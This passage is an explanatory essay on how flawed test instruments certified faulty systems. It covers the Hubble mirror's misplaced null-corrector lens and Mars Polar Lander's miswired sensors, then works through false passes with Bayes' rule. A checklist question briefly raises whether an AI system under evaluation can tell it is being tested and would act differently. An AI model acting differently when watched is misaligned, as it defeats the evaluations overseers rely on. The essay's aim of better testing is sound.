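# Flawed test instruments that certified faulty systems, from the Hubble mirror to Mars Polar Lander

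## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

Engineers test a system to find its faults before anybody depends on it. If the test finds none, the people in charge usually treat the system as sound, but that conclusion is justified only if the test itself works. A misplaced lens in the test apparatus, or a wire connected to the wrong terminal, can let a faulty system pass, and the record of that pass looks like any other. Two American spacecraft failures of the 1990s are among the best documented cases. Anyone who reads the results of an AI evaluation has the same problem. Such an evaluation uses a set of tasks, an environment and a scoring method to measure what an AI system can or will do.

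NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope on 24 April 1990. Above the atmosphere, its 2.4-metre main mirror was expected to produce images ten times sharper than the best from the ground, but the telescope would not focus properly. It was designed to focus 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the actual radius was 0.7 arcseconds. According to NASA's *Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), by a board of in-house and outside experts, the main mirror was too flat away from its centre, with an error ten times the tolerance. The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, had finished polishing the mirror in 1981, and the final test data had shown it to be better than the specification. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the flaw threatened as many as half of the planned experiments and observations.

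Mars Polar Lander left Earth on 3 January 1999 and reached Mars on 3 December, apparently working normally. Its signal stopped on schedule as it turned to enter the atmosphere. It should have touched down twelve minutes later and sent its first transmission from the ground 24 minutes after that, but none came. The project had left out telemetry for the descent to hold down costs, so investigators had no data from the last minutes. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission for NASA. Its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) expresses little doubt that the probable cause was a premature shutdown of the descent engines, though the board could not positively rule out other causes. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. A system test before launch had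 not revealed the fault.

### Some terms

Here, *test instrument* means everything that produces the verdict, not just the gauge or sensor. It includes the rest of the apparatus, its wiring, any simulator, the procedure and the scoring rule. A parent checking a child for fever relies on the thermometer, where it is placed, how long it stays there and a cut-off such as 38 °C. A mistake in any of these can lead the parent to send a sick child to school.

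JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines *calibration* as a two-step operation carried out under specified conditions. Someone first establishes how the instrument's readings relate to standards of known value, with the uncertainties on both sides, and then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. A cook who puts a one-kilogram weight on the kitchen scales, sees 1,050 grams and from then on subtracts about 5% has done a rough version of this. The conditions matter because the same scales may read differently on a carpet.

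JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations* has separate entries for accuracy and precision, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. *Precision* is how closely repeated readings agree, and *accuracy* is how close they are to the true value. A bathroom scale that shows 70.0 kilograms five times in a row for a man who weighs 74 is precise but inaccurate. Repeated weighing would reveal scatter in the readings, but not a constant four-kilogram error. Hubble's mirror was also precise but inaccurate. Perkin-Elmer polished it until it matched its optical template to better than 0.014 wave rms (the root-mean-square error of the reflected light, measured in wavelengths). But the template had the wrong shape, and the mirror's true error was 0.4 wave, nearly thirty times as large.

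That agreement with a bad template was a *false pass*, a passing result for a system that has the very fault the test was meant to detect. A car with worn brakes that passes inspection is another example. A false pass need not look marginal. George Rodney, then NASA's head of safety and mission quality, sat on the Hubble board and wrote a separate account of the project's quality control, *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*. He wrote there that the final test data for the mirror appeared "perfect".

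A *gross error* is a mistake far larger than the tolerance. The Hubble board described it as "a mistake in the process". A carpenter who reads 48 on the tape as 84 has made a gross error, while one who cuts a shelf two millimetres short has only been imprecise. A crude check can catch a gross error, such as holding the shelf up to the wall. NASA concluded that a test far less demanding than a full-accuracy one could have checked for an error of the size that occurred in the telescope.

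A *positive control* is a specimen known to contain the fault, which the tester uses to check whether the test can detect it. For example, if a metal detector has been silent all morning, a guard can walk through it carrying a bunch of keys. If it stays silent, its earlier silence is no evidence that people weren't carrying metal.

### Three ways for a fault to get through

After a failure, people tend to call the testing inadequate. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) uses that word for the testing on all three Mars missions lost in 1999: Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2. The word covers quite different problems, which call for different remedies.

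Deep Space 2, a pair of small probes that travelled with Mars Polar Lander, flew without an impact test of a complete probe with its power on. The probes were to strike the surface at about 200 metres per second, which would subject the rear part of each to a shock of some 60,000 times Earth's gravity. The project had planned the test but dropped it midway through development, partly to protect the schedule and partly because it judged that the test article would be more useful in a non-destructive test. The project discussed this at a risk review in June 1998, and senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed. Neither probe was ever heard from, and JPL identified four plausible causes but did not settle on a probable one. The decision was perhaps a bad gamble, but the people who made it knew they had not tested whether a complete, powered probe would survive the impact.

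In other cases a sound measurement exists and nobody acts on it. Mars Climate Orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere by mistake in September 1999 because Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, had supplied navigation data in English units where the specification called for metric ones. The same error caused navigation anomalies during the cruise to Mars, which the navigators noticed but, NASA found, did not pursue far enough to learn the cause. The case is not a pure one, because these were in-flight readings rather than a formal test, and the pre-launch software testing was also poor. But the navigators already had the evidence. They needed time, staff and a rule that an unexplained reading stays open until somebody explains it, and more testing would not obviously have helped them.

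People can run a test and accept its result even though the test itself is flawed. The device that certified Hubble's mirror had a lens 1.3 millimetres out of position, and the touchdown sensors in Mars Polar Lander's system test were miswired. In such cases, the records show a pass and no missing test, so they give no cause for concern.

A single project can have more than one of these problems. Hubble's main test was wrong, and the staff explained away two auxiliary measurements that were right. Unlike a missing test, a wrong test can end a justified worry. After the loss of the orbiter, JPL gathered more than 50 senior technical experts to look for anything that might destroy the lander. They considered a premature signal from the touchdown sensors, which is the probable cause of the crash. Lockheed Martin then described how it had designed and tested the software, and by JPL's account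 the team had no concerns after that. If Lockheed Martin had said that it had never tested the software, the experts would presumably have kept asking.

### How much one pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to put numbers on this. For a fault and a pass it reads:

P(fault | pass) = P(pass | fault) × P(fault) / P(pass)

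The left-hand side is the chance that a system is faulty given that it has passed. Suppose, using invented round figures, that 10% of systems are faulty before testing. A working instrument passes every sound system and 2% of the faulty ones. There is also a 5% chance that the instrument is blind, meaning that it passes everything it tests. The example also assumes that a blind instrument stays blind on every run, that blindness is no more likely when the system is faulty than when it is sound, and that a working instrument's misses are random and independent from one run to the next.

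If the instrument were certain to work, a faulty system would pass with probability 0.02, and the chance of a fault after one pass would be

0.10 × 0.02 / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.002 / 0.902 ≈ 0.22%

With the 5% doubt, a faulty system can pass in two ways. It meets a working instrument and slips through (0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019), or it meets a blind one (0.05 × 1 = 0.05). Together these make 0.069, and so

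0.10 × 0.069 / (0.10 × 0.069 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.0069 / 0.9069 ≈ 0.76%

One passed test still lowers the risk that a system is faulty from 10% to under 1%. But the remaining risk is more than three times what it would be with a trustworthy instrument, and most of it now comes from the chance that the instrument is flawed. This is easier to see by counting cases among 10,000 systems, each with its own instrument.

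| | Systems | Pass once | Pass ten times running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Faulty, instrument works | 950 | 19 | 0 |
| Faulty, instrument blind | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty share of those that pass | | 69 of 9,069 (0.76%) | 50 of 9,050 (0.55%) |

Of the 69 false passes after one test, 50 come from blind instruments. Repeating the test on the same instrument eliminates almost all of the other 19, and after a second pass the chance of a fault is 0.56%. The next eight passes lower it by only about 0.005 percentage points. A thousand more would make no useful difference, because a blind instrument passes a faulty system every time. If the instrument were certain to work, ten passes would make a fault almost impossible.

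The passes are also weak evidence about whether the instrument works. Most systems are sound, so a working instrument and one that can't detect faults give the same result nearly every time. After ten passes, the chance that the instrument can't detect faults rises only from 5% to about 5.5%.

Checking the instrument lowers the chance of an undetected fault more than repeating the test does. If an inspection halves the chance that the instrument is blind, from 5% to 2.5%, a single pass leaves a 0.49% chance of a fault, which is lower than ten passes could achieve without the inspection. A positive control, which means testing a system with a known fault, can lower it further. If the instrument rejects that system, the instrument is not blind (on these assumptions), and the chance of a fault in the system that passed once drops to the 0.22% of the ideal case. If the instrument passes the faulty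 system, the chance that it is blind rises from 5% to about 72%, and the earlier pass is only weak evidence that the other system is sound.

Treating misses as random is generous. If the 2% are particular faults too faint for the instrument to register, every run will miss them, and the risk after ten passes will still be 0.76%, the same as after one. The assumption that blindness and faults are unrelated can be much less accurate. Perkin-Elmer used the same device to shape Hubble's mirror and later to certify it, so one mistake both caused the fault and concealed it (engineers call this a common-mode error). If every blind instrument in the example also spoiled the system it tested, the chance of a fault after one pass would be 5.7% instead of 0.76%.

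The 5% chance that the instrument is useless is the hardest figure to obtain in practice. People rarely write down such an estimate, and they may be acting as if it were zero. Witnesses told the Hubble investigators that they had absolute confidence in the device used to certify the mirror, but Rodney reports that an intensive review of the data did not support that confidence.

### Questions for the person who accepts the pass

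The person who approves the telescope, the lander or the AI system usually hasn't run the test. The arithmetic suggests that this person should spend less effort counting passes and more answering the following questions.

1. Did anyone check the finished instrument against something outside itself, and is there a record of it?
2. If another instrument gave a different reading, who found out which of the two was wrong, and how?
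3. Could a single mistake have misled both the main test and the check on it?
4. Did the test put the system in the state in which it will operate, and did anyone run it again after each repair, including repairs to the test?
5. Where a simulator stood in for a real part, what evidence is there that the two behave alike?
6. In an AI evaluation, can a capable system actually complete the tasks, and does the scoring accept right answers and reject wrong ones?
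7. Can the AI system tell that it is under test, and would it act differently if it could?
8. Has the evaluation ever caught a fault that somebody planted on purpose, and do its graders (the programs, people or AI models that mark the answers) make different mistakes from one another?
9. Which of the habits that would have saved a mirror or a lander still work when the thing under test is an AI system?

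## How a misassembled instrument gave Hubble's mirror the wrong shape

The instrument used to certify Hubble's main mirror consisted of two small mirrors and a lens that sat 1.3 millimetres out of place. Perkin-Elmer's staff never re-measured the instrument after assembling it, and investigators later found no proof that anyone had certified it.

### Why the mirror needed a null corrector

A concave mirror shaped like part of a sphere is easy to test. Light from a small source at the centre of the sphere meets the surface head-on and returns along the same path. An optician can check this with an interferometer, which splits a beam of light, sends one part to the mirror and recombines the returning light with the other part. The two waves reinforce each other where they are in step and cancel where they are out of step, producing bright and dark bands called fringes. If the set-up is slightly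 tilted, a perfect sphere gives straight, evenly spaced fringes, and a bump or hollow in the glass bends them. In the tests of Hubble's mirror, the step from one fringe to the next represented a height difference of half a wavelength on the glass, about 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre).

Unfortunately, a spherical mirror makes a poor telescope. Rays that strike it near the edge come to a focus closer to the mirror than rays that strike it near the middle, so a star becomes a blurred disc. Opticians call this spherical aberration. Telescope makers avoid it by making the mirror aspheric, which here means flattening it slightly towards the edge. The height z of such a surface above its own centre, at a distance r from the axis, is approximately

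z ≈ r²/(2R) + (1 + k)·r⁴/(8R³)

R is the radius of curvature at the centre, and k, the conic constant, determines the type of curve. A sphere has k = 0, a paraboloid has k = −1, and a hyperboloid has k below −1. Hubble's main mirror is a hyperboloid. In NASA's figures for the design, R is 11,040 millimetres, the usable part of the mirror extends to r = 1,200 millimetres, and k is −1.0022985. A sphere with the same curvature at its centre differs only in the r⁴ term, so at the edge the mirror should lie lower than the sphere by 1.0023 × 1,200⁴/(8 × 11,040³), or about 0.19 millimetres.

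That is about 300 wavelengths of the red laser light Perkin-Elmer used, while the company was aiming for errors of about a hundredth of a wavelength. An interferometer pointed straight at the mirror would have shown densely packed fringes, nearly all of them caused by the mirror's intended shape.

A null corrector removes the effect of that intended shape from the interference pattern. Su explains in *How Hubble Space Telescope failed* that it bends the interferometer's spherical wave so that the wave meets the aspheric surface at right angles everywhere. A correct mirror reflects the light back along its path, and the optician sees the straight fringes that a sphere would produce. Any deviation from straight fringes indicates an error.

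The pattern shows only the difference between the mirror and the wave that the corrector projects. Similarly, a mason might check a curved wall by holding a wooden template against it and looking for daylight between them. If the template is cut wrong, he will trim the wall until no daylight shows, and the wall will have the same error as the template.

### How Perkin-Elmer tested and polished in turn

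Rough grinding began in December 1978 at Perkin-Elmer's plant in Wilton, Connecticut. From then on, the opticians repeatedly measured the surface and polished the places that stood too high. At Wilton they used a refractive null corrector, which contains only lenses, and brought the mirror to within about one wavelength rms of its intended shape. Rodney found that this phase took 86 weeks instead of the planned 50.

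The company then moved the mirror to its plant in nearby Danbury, where it switched to the reflective null corrector. The corrector and its interferometer stood at the top of a test tower, and the mirror lay below on 128 supports that balanced its weight to give it the shape it would have in orbit. Technicians raised the mirror towards the corrector until the fringes were straight and then photographed them. They scanned the film to locate the centre of each fringe, and a computer turned the positions into a contour map of the errors.

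Rodney notes that Perkin-Elmer's computer-controlled polishing machine also used the readings from the reflective null corrector. An error in the corrector could therefore end up in the mirror without anyone making another mistake. Each round of polishing matched the mirror more closely to the corrector's faulty template, taking it further from the shape the telescope needed. Polishing ended in April 1981, and the final test took place in February 1982, after the mirror had received its reflective coating.

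### Why the company chose a reflective design

Earlier telescope makers had used refractive null correctors. *Hubble & how we used A/O to fix it*, a lecture by a member of the investigating board's staff (Breckinridge, 2015), explains that Perkin-Elmer did not think one would be good enough for the final polishing, because the glass in a lens is never perfectly uniform and slightly distorts the light passing through it. A mirror reflects light at its surface, so only the smoothness of that surface limits its accuracy. Breckinridge puts the advantage at a factor of 10 to 100. However, a reflective corrector is mechanically more complicated and harder to measure.

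Perkin-Elmer's device had two spherical mirrors and one small lens, called the field lens. Reflective correctors more commonly have a single mirror. According to Su, the larger mirror had a usable diameter of less than 25 centimetres and the lens less than 2.5 centimetres. An engineer could calculate the wave that the device produced from the dimensions of the three parts, the type of glass and the gaps between the parts. The gaps had to be right to within 10 micrometres. Staff could remeasure them at any time through openings in the sides of the housing, which is impossible with a traditional stack of lenses. NASA's board reported that this feature helped Perkin-Elmer win the contract.

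The ability to re-measure mattered because a null corrector was hard to test as a whole. In a design memorandum that Rodney quotes, Perkin-Elmer's engineers wrote that no single test could periodically verify the complete assembly, and that they would have to certify it by evaluating the separate parts and monitoring the critical steps of the alignment. The plan was reasonable for a device with three parts and a few gaps, provided that somebody measured the gaps correctly, but it included no test of the finished device that might reveal a wrong measurement.

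Opticians later found a way to run such a test. Burge's *Certification of null correctors for primary mirrors* describes a computer-generated hologram that reflects light as a perfect main mirror would. An optician measures the hologram through the null corrector, and if the two agree, both are probably right. The method could determine the conic constants of two correctors to within 78 parts per million, far less than the error of about 11,000 parts per million in the conic constant of Hubble's mirror.

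### How the lens ended up 1.3 millimetres out of place

Perkin-Elmer made Hubble's corrector by modifying a reflective null corrector it had already built for a 1.5-metre demonstration mirror. It fitted a new field lens and changed the gaps between the parts.

To set the gaps, the staff used three metering rods as standards of length. The rods were made of Invar, an alloy that hardly expands when it warms up. The relevant rod was about 58 centimetres long and fixed the distance between the field lens and the centre of curvature of the lower mirror. The centre of curvature is a point in empty air, so the operator marked it by focusing the interferometer's beam there, then moved the rod until its rounded, polished end sat at the focus. Light then reflected off the rod end and back along its path, and the operator could see from the resulting fringes that the rod was in position. Finally, the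 operator brought the lens up to the other end of the rod.

This works only if the beam strikes the middle of the rod end. To keep the rod centred, Perkin-Elmer put a *field cap* over it, a metal cover with a small hole for the beam. The top of the cap had a nonreflecting coating, so a beam that missed the hole should not have been reflected. But some of the coating had broken away next to the hole and exposed shiny metal. NASA's board concluded that the operator had focused on this exposed metal, which would have reflected the beam just as the rod end did but lay about 1.3 millimetres higher. With the cap at the focus instead of the rod end, the rod stood 1.3 millimetres too close to the lens, so the lens had to move down by the same amount.

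The adjustment screws could not move the lens that far, so the staff inserted spacers between the lens and the plate that held the lower mirror. The spacers allowed the lens to reach the rod but left it out of position by 130 times the tolerance.

The spacers were the plainest warning during the assembly, and noticing them took no knowledge of optics. Rodney reports that the original design analysis had predicted few significant changes to the existing hardware. Somebody might still have thought little of the spacers, because the unit was a conversion with a new lens and new distances, and parts of a converted device often need some packing to fit. But if a part wouldn't reach its expected position, either the part or the position was wrong, and the staff apparently never considered that it might be the position. The board thought the spacers should have led to a formal review of their cause.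 A NASA representative recalled approving one, but nobody has found the paperwork. The staff also failed to secure the adjustment mechanism against accidental movement, which was a specified step and easy to inspect.

### How wrong the mirror was

The board put the conic constant of the finished mirror at −1.013236. It combined several kinds of evidence to get this figure, including the measured position of the lens. The difference from the design value is −0.0109375, and the r⁴ term of the formula turns it into a height:

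Δz ≈ Δk·r⁴/(8R³) = −0.0109375 × 1,200⁴/(8 × 11,040³) ≈ −0.0021 millimetres

The edge of the mirror was about 2.1 micrometres too low because Perkin-Elmer had polished away too much glass. Popular accounts often give 2.2 micrometres, which follows from a slightly later estimate of the conic constant, −1.0139 ± 0.0005. Burrows (1991) reports in *Hubble Space Telescope optics* that all the corrective optics were designed from this estimate. The mirror's radius of curvature was also 1.7 millimetres longer than planned, but this was harmless. NASA concluded that the telescope would still have given ideal images if the conic constant had been right.

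An error of 2.1 micrometres at the edge doesn't look much like the 0.4 wave rms that NASA reported, but the two figures agree. A dip in a mirror lengthens the path of the light twice, once on the way in and once on the way out, so the error in the light wave at the edge is 4.2 micrometres, or about 6.7 wavelengths of the red laser. (Breckinridge gives 6.6.) The rms figure is an average over the whole mirror, and it applies after the best possible refocusing, which cancels a large part of the error. For an error that grows as r⁴ and reaches W wavelengths at the edge, the standard formula for what remains is

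rms = W·(1 − ε²)²/(6√5)

Here ε is the fraction of the mirror's radius that the smaller mirror in front of it blocks. Fienup, Marron and colleagues (1993), in *Hubble Space Telescope characterized by using phase-retrieval algorithms*, use ε = 0.330 for Hubble. With W = 6.7, the result is 0.4 wave.

The same numbers explain the 10-micrometre tolerance. A displacement of 1.3 millimetres caused 0.4 wave of error, so if the error grows in proportion to the displacement, 10 micrometres would have caused roughly 0.003 wave. That is well within the 0.01 wave accuracy that Perkin-Elmer expected of the device.

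The main test could not reveal an error of this type. The final fringes were almost perfectly straight, and the mirror matched the template to better than 0.014 wave rms. Perkin-Elmer also examined the fine texture of the surface, because small ripples scatter ultraviolet light. Montagnino (1986), in *Test And Evaluation Of The Hubble Space Telescope*, published four years before the launch, reports that measurements of small patches of the mirror could detect ripples at the 0.002-micrometre level. The error in the overall shape was about a thousand times larger, but the patches were too small to show it, and the only accepted test of the whole surface used the misplaced lens.

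### Why nobody measured the device again

On the 1.5-metre version of the corrector, the metering rods fitted inside the assembled unit, so staff could check the gaps at any time to within a micrometre. Hubble's version had larger gaps and needed longer rods. Perkin-Elmer made the longest rod as a single piece, which did not fit once the lens and the interferometer were in place. Rodney explains that to use the rod again, staff would have had to remove the lens or the interferometer, which would have disturbed the alignment. NASA's board pointed out that a two-piece rod would have solved the problem.

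The corrector had thus lost the feature that helped win the contract before it ever measured Hubble's mirror. The board found no record of this change. The plan was still to certify the device by measuring its gaps, although the most important gap was now inaccessible.

The sources differ on how careful the original assembly was. Breckinridge says nobody double-checked the spacing, but Rodney, who read the laboratory notes, saw signs of a rigorous effort to check and cross-check every measurement. Both could be right. An operator who focuses on the bare patch of the cap, records the position, and repeats the procedure with the same rod and cap is likely to get the same answer to within a few micrometres. Repeating the measurement this way tests the operator's consistency but not whether the beam is on the right surface.

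Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the reflective null corrector "certified" and the programme's two other optical devices "uncertified", and they used these labels to dismiss readings from the other two that pointed to the error. NASA's board found that nobody had defined either term, and it could find no document certifying the reflective corrector. In a June 1983 report, two years after the polishing, the company stated that it had certified the device by measuring its components and the assembly. Rodney judged that the formal reports lacked the detail to serve as certification papers. The reports relied on references to the 1.5-metre programme to establish the device's pedigree. The earlier corrector had proper build records, but they covered a device with a different lens and different gaps. By contrast, inspectors had witnessed the assembly of the "uncertified" refractive corrector and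 signed the inspection sheets, although Rodney did not think either device had an acceptable pedigree by normal aerospace standards.

Some caution is needed about the missing papers, because so many were lost. According to Breckinridge, boxes of notebooks, interferograms and drawings had gone to the city dump several months before the launch, after a dispute over the cost of storing them. The only mechanical drawing of the reflective corrector that the investigators could find was in a publicity photograph, which showed it hanging in front of the device, and they had the photograph enhanced to read it. A certificate might have been in one of the discarded boxes, but the company's formal test reports survived, and one would expect them to cite a proper certificate.

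NASA's board found that the corrector counted as standard test equipment. Flight hardware had to pass through rigorous documentation and review, but test equipment did not, and no government rule in the contract required Perkin-Elmer to keep records of it. Rodney calls the corrector "special" test equipment and reads the contract as requiring quality staff to monitor its construction. Under either classification, it lay outside the formal system for reporting faults in flight hardware. The shape of the flight mirror depended directly on the corrector, and the board thought that managers should have moved it into a stricter class.

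The quality staff could not make up for this. Perkin-Elmer assembled the corrector in a cipher-locked measurement laboratory that only the measurement engineers from Wilton could enter. The company's quality manager said he didn't know about the work until the device came out of the room. NASA's one quality representative covered two plants that ran almost around the clock, and his superior had told him to leave the measurement area to the engineers. During the mirror tests, the main duty of Perkin-Elmer's quality representative was to make sure nobody dropped anything on the mirror. Witnesses explained the locked door by trade secrets and classified defence technology. Rodney was not convinced, because the quality manager had the necessary clearances, and concluded that the only remaining reason was that inspections were expected to cause delays.

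It is hard to know whether an inspector would have caught the mistake. NASA's board thought the error probably would never have occurred if Perkin-Elmer had rigorously applied its own quality plan. That may be too confident, since most of the inspectors knew little about optics and the patch of bare metal on the cap was tiny. But the spacers and the unsecured screws were clearly visible, and an inspector with a copy of the procedure could have asked about both.

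### How the error came to light in orbit

Hubble had so many problems in the first weeks after its launch in April 1990 that a badly focused picture did not stand out. Its solar panels flexed and shook the telescope whenever it passed into or out of the Earth's shadow. Only three of the first 16 attempts to lock on to guide stars succeeded. On 21 May the New York Times printed an early image of a double star on its front page and, as Breckinridge recalls, reported that the telescope's performance had amazed astronomers.

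The controllers tried to sharpen the images by moving the smaller, secondary mirror along the axis to refocus, tilting it and shifting it sideways, but none of these adjustments helped. Onboard sensors that measured the shape of the light wave showed strong spherical aberration, and so did the main camera. The analysts' simulated star images looked like the real ones when they included 0.5 wave rms of this error at the images' wavelength of 547 nanometres. That is equivalent to 0.43 wave at the wavelength of Perkin-Elmer's laser. The project manager announced the failure on 21 June, according to the board, although a later NASA article gives the date as 27 June.

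The images also showed which mirror was at fault. A badly shaped secondary mirror would have produced coma as well, an error that makes stars away from the centre of the view look like small comets. The analysts saw no significant coma, so they suspected the main mirror.

NASA set up its board of investigation on 2 July. The board impounded the equipment at the Danbury plant, which now belonged to Hughes, and found the reflective null corrector still at the top of its tower, where it had stood unused since 1982. This was lucky, because the device was the best surviving record of the mirror's shape, which engineers would need to know to design corrective optics. The board therefore barred anyone from moving, adjusting or dismantling the corrector.

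The investigators first had to establish that the device had not changed in eight years. On 22 July they placed beneath it the inverse null corrector, which was designed to imitate the reflection of a perfect main mirror, and photographed the fringes. The photograph was virtually identical to one from June 1982 in an employee's notebook, and both showed spherical aberration.

Spherical aberration is symmetrical around the axis of an optical system, which narrowed the search. The board considered three causes: the field lens was in backwards, it was made of the wrong glass, or a gap along the axis was wrong. A wrong gap seemed highly unlikely at first because of how Perkin-Elmer had set the gaps. But the lens was the right way round. Its focal length was also right, as were those of two spare lenses from the same batch, so the glass was correct and a wrong gap was the only remaining candidate.

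The original rod still did not fit, so the investigators measured the gap another way. They shone a parallel beam up through the field lens, placed a flat mirror where the beam came to a focus, about 55 centimetres above the lens, and measured down from the flat mirror to the lower mirror of the corrector. They found that the lens was about 1.3 millimetres too far from the lower mirror. They then made a new lightweight rod and measured the distance directly, which confirmed the error to within 0.1 millimetres. All the other gaps were correct.

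From the lens's actual position, the board could calculate the shape the corrector would have given the mirror. This shape accounted for most of the error in the orbital images, and fringes that Perkin-Elmer had recorded through the refractive corrector in 1981 gave nearly the same result.

The repair, however, needed a more exact figure than "most of the error". The 1.3-millimetre displacement was uncertain by 0.1 millimetres, or nearly 8%, and corrective optics of the wrong strength would have left some of the blur. NASA therefore also had several groups work out the mirror's shape from the star images alone. Breckinridge, who managed the contracts for this work, counts ten groups using six independent methods.

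Fienup and colleagues used *phase retrieval*, in which a computer searches for the wave error that would turn a point of light into the observed blurred image. They calculated that, with the same number of photons in the brightest pixel, the smallest achievable error in the estimate was about ten times lower for a star well out of focus than for one in focus. They also had to subtract a small aberration in the camera's own optics. Their final estimate of the conic constant was −1.0144, which makes the mirror's edge 2.3 micrometres too low. They concluded that the aberration was somewhat larger than the one engineers were then designing the corrections for. *Hubble Space Telescope prescription retrieval*, by Redding, Dumont and Yu, also used orbital images, and its result agreed with studies of the test equipment.

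The published values for the mirror's conic constant range from −1.0132 to −1.0144, a spread of about a tenth of the total error. Estimates based on the displaced lens in Danbury and on the blurred star images from orbit give nearly the same mirror shape, so the spread does not affect the explanation of the failure, though it mattered for building the corrective optics.

### Which parts of the story are a reconstruction

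The position of the lens and its effect on the mirror are known from measurements, but how the lens got there is uncertain. NASA's board called the cause of the spacing error "a matter of conjecture" because it never found the records that would have settled it. Nobody is on record as having seen the operator focus on the cap. The investigators did not think of the cap until September 1990, when Hughes noticed that a reflection from it would produce an error of about the right size.

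The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial but good. The coating on the cap is indeed missing next to the hole. The cap's height is close to the measured displacement of 1.3 millimetres, which an unrelated slip would have been very unlikely to produce. When the investigators repeated the procedure with the original equipment, they found the mistake "quite easy, even probable". The account of the screws and the spacers is weaker, since it rests partly on what people remembered ten years later. The board described its scenario as the most likely cause, whereas Rodney presents the reflection from the cap as fact.

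Even if the cap turned out not to have caused the spacing error, the diagnosis of the mirror would stand, because it depends only on where the lens was. A second measurement of the gap with a different tool, like the one the board made in 1990, would have exposed the 1.3-millimetre error, whatever its cause.

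## Judging two instruments that disagree, and the Hubble readings that were dismissed

In 1981 two other optical devices at Perkin-Elmer recorded the error that the reflective null corrector had put into Hubble's mirror. The staff dismissed those readings and blamed the devices because they considered the reflective null corrector more precise. NASA's board also identified two occasions when a careful look at other data might have revealed the fault. These warnings required no extra tests, but someone had to find out which of two conflicting instruments was wrong.

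### Four missed warnings

The earliest warning came from the inverse null corrector, which simulated a perfect main mirror. It should produce straight fringes when tested through a sound reflective null corrector. The staff set it up in the laboratory as soon as they had assembled the reflective corrector, and they saw the curved fringes of spherical aberration. The company had not yet used the reflective corrector to guide any polishing, so it could have fixed the problem just by finding one misplaced lens.

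The staff then moved the reflective corrector to the top of the test tower. They swung the inverse device beneath it at the beginning and end of each test sequence. The same curves appeared every time, and no adjustment removed them. A photograph from February 1981 shows several wavelengths of aberration. But the technicians used the device only to check that the set-up was still aligned, so an unchanging pattern presumably reassured them, whatever its shape. They attributed the curves to wrong spacings among the inverse device's own lenses. Rodney reports, citing the former employee Abe Offner, that the engineers had apparently intended the device to partially calibrate the whole test system, but nobody used it that way.

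A second opportunity came when the mirror moved from Wilton to Danbury, probably around the summer of 1980, judging by the length of the Wilton phase. The opticians could compare photographs of the mirror taken through the refractive null corrector at Wilton with the first ones taken through the reflective corrector at Danbury. The mirror was still rough, but any difference between the two correctors' readings of the same mirror would have come from the correctors. NASA's board thought that staff could have noticed the discrepancy, but it also found the records of the transfer unclear. The mirror seemed to meet the requirements for the move, and nobody raised a concern.

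In May 1981, a month after polishing ended, the opticians used the refractive corrector again, this time to measure the curvature at the mirror's centre. The reflective corrector could not do this because its mirrors had holes in the middle. The opticians placed a calibrated spherical mirror in the central hole of the main mirror and compared its fringes with those just outside the hole. The photograph covers the whole mirror, and its fringes are plainly curved, but the procedure required analysis of only the innermost zone, so nobody interpreted the rest. Several analysts did so in 1990 and found 0.4 wave rms of spherical aberration. The mirror did not yet have its reflective coating in May 1981, so Perkin-Elmer could presumably still have repolished it.

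The weakest of the four warnings was a focus test on the assembled telescope, which the company ran several times before and after shipping it to Lockheed. The beam was only about 0.3 metres wide (NASA's board also gives 0.36) and covered roughly 2% of the mirror's area. Spherical aberration separates the focus of the rim from the focus near the axis by 16N²W, where N is the telescope's focal ratio and W is the error in the light wave at the rim. For Hubble this gives 16 × 24² × 4.2 micrometres, or about 39 millimetres, which would have been obvious to anybody who compared a patch near the rim with one near the middle. But the r⁴ formula for the error implies that a single 0.3-metre patch near the rim would have had only about 0.06 wave rms left after refocusing. The telescope also lay on its side and sagged under its own weight, and the staff checked only the position of the focus.

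Lew Allen, who chaired the board, told reporters that three clear warnings all occurred in 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Tests That Found Hubble Flaw Ignored, Probe Finds*. Dated photographs in the board's report show that the two strongest came before 1982.

| Warning | Date | What it showed | Accuracy of the instrument | Why nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse null corrector below the reflective one | From the first laboratory set-up; photograph of February 1981 | Several wavelengths of spherical aberration instead of straight fringes | 0.14 wave | Staff blamed the inverse device's lens spacings |
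| Comparison of the two correctors' readings at the move to Danbury | About summer 1980 | A difference that staff could have noticed | 0.02 wave rms (refractive corrector) | The mirror seemed to meet the transfer requirements |
| Curvature test with the refractive null corrector | May 1981 | 0.4 wave rms of spherical aberration | 0.02 wave rms | The procedure concerned only the innermost zone, and staff thought the device less reliable |
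| Partial-aperture focus test | After the telescope's assembly | Possible signs of the error in data that nobody analysed for it | Unknown | Small patch, sagging telescope, interest only in focus |

### When a coarse instrument can contradict a fine one

Perkin-Elmer had concluded that only the reflective null corrector could reach an accuracy of 0.01 wave rms. NASA's board traced the dismissal of other instruments' readings to this belief. The staff reasoned that a device not accurate enough to approve the mirror could not cast doubt on it either.

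This confuses approving a mirror with rejecting one. The error in the mirror was ten times the tolerance, so the tolerance was about 0.04 wave. An instrument accurate to 0.14 wave cannot show that a mirror meets that tolerance, because even a reading of zero would allow an error three times as large. But if it reads 0.4 wave, the true value should lie between 0.26 and 0.54 wave. Even the lowest of these is more than six times the tolerance, so the instrument is accurate enough to reject this mirror.

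Two instruments rarely agree exactly, so the question is whether a disagreement is larger than their ordinary errors can explain. A common measure is

n = |a − b| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where a and b are the two readings and u₁ and u₂ are the uncertainties of the instruments. The formula assumes that their errors are unrelated. The reflective corrector showed almost no aberration, with a claimed uncertainty of 0.01 wave. The refractive corrector showed 0.4 wave, with an uncertainty of 0.02:

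n = 0.4 / √(0.01² + 0.02²) ≈ 18
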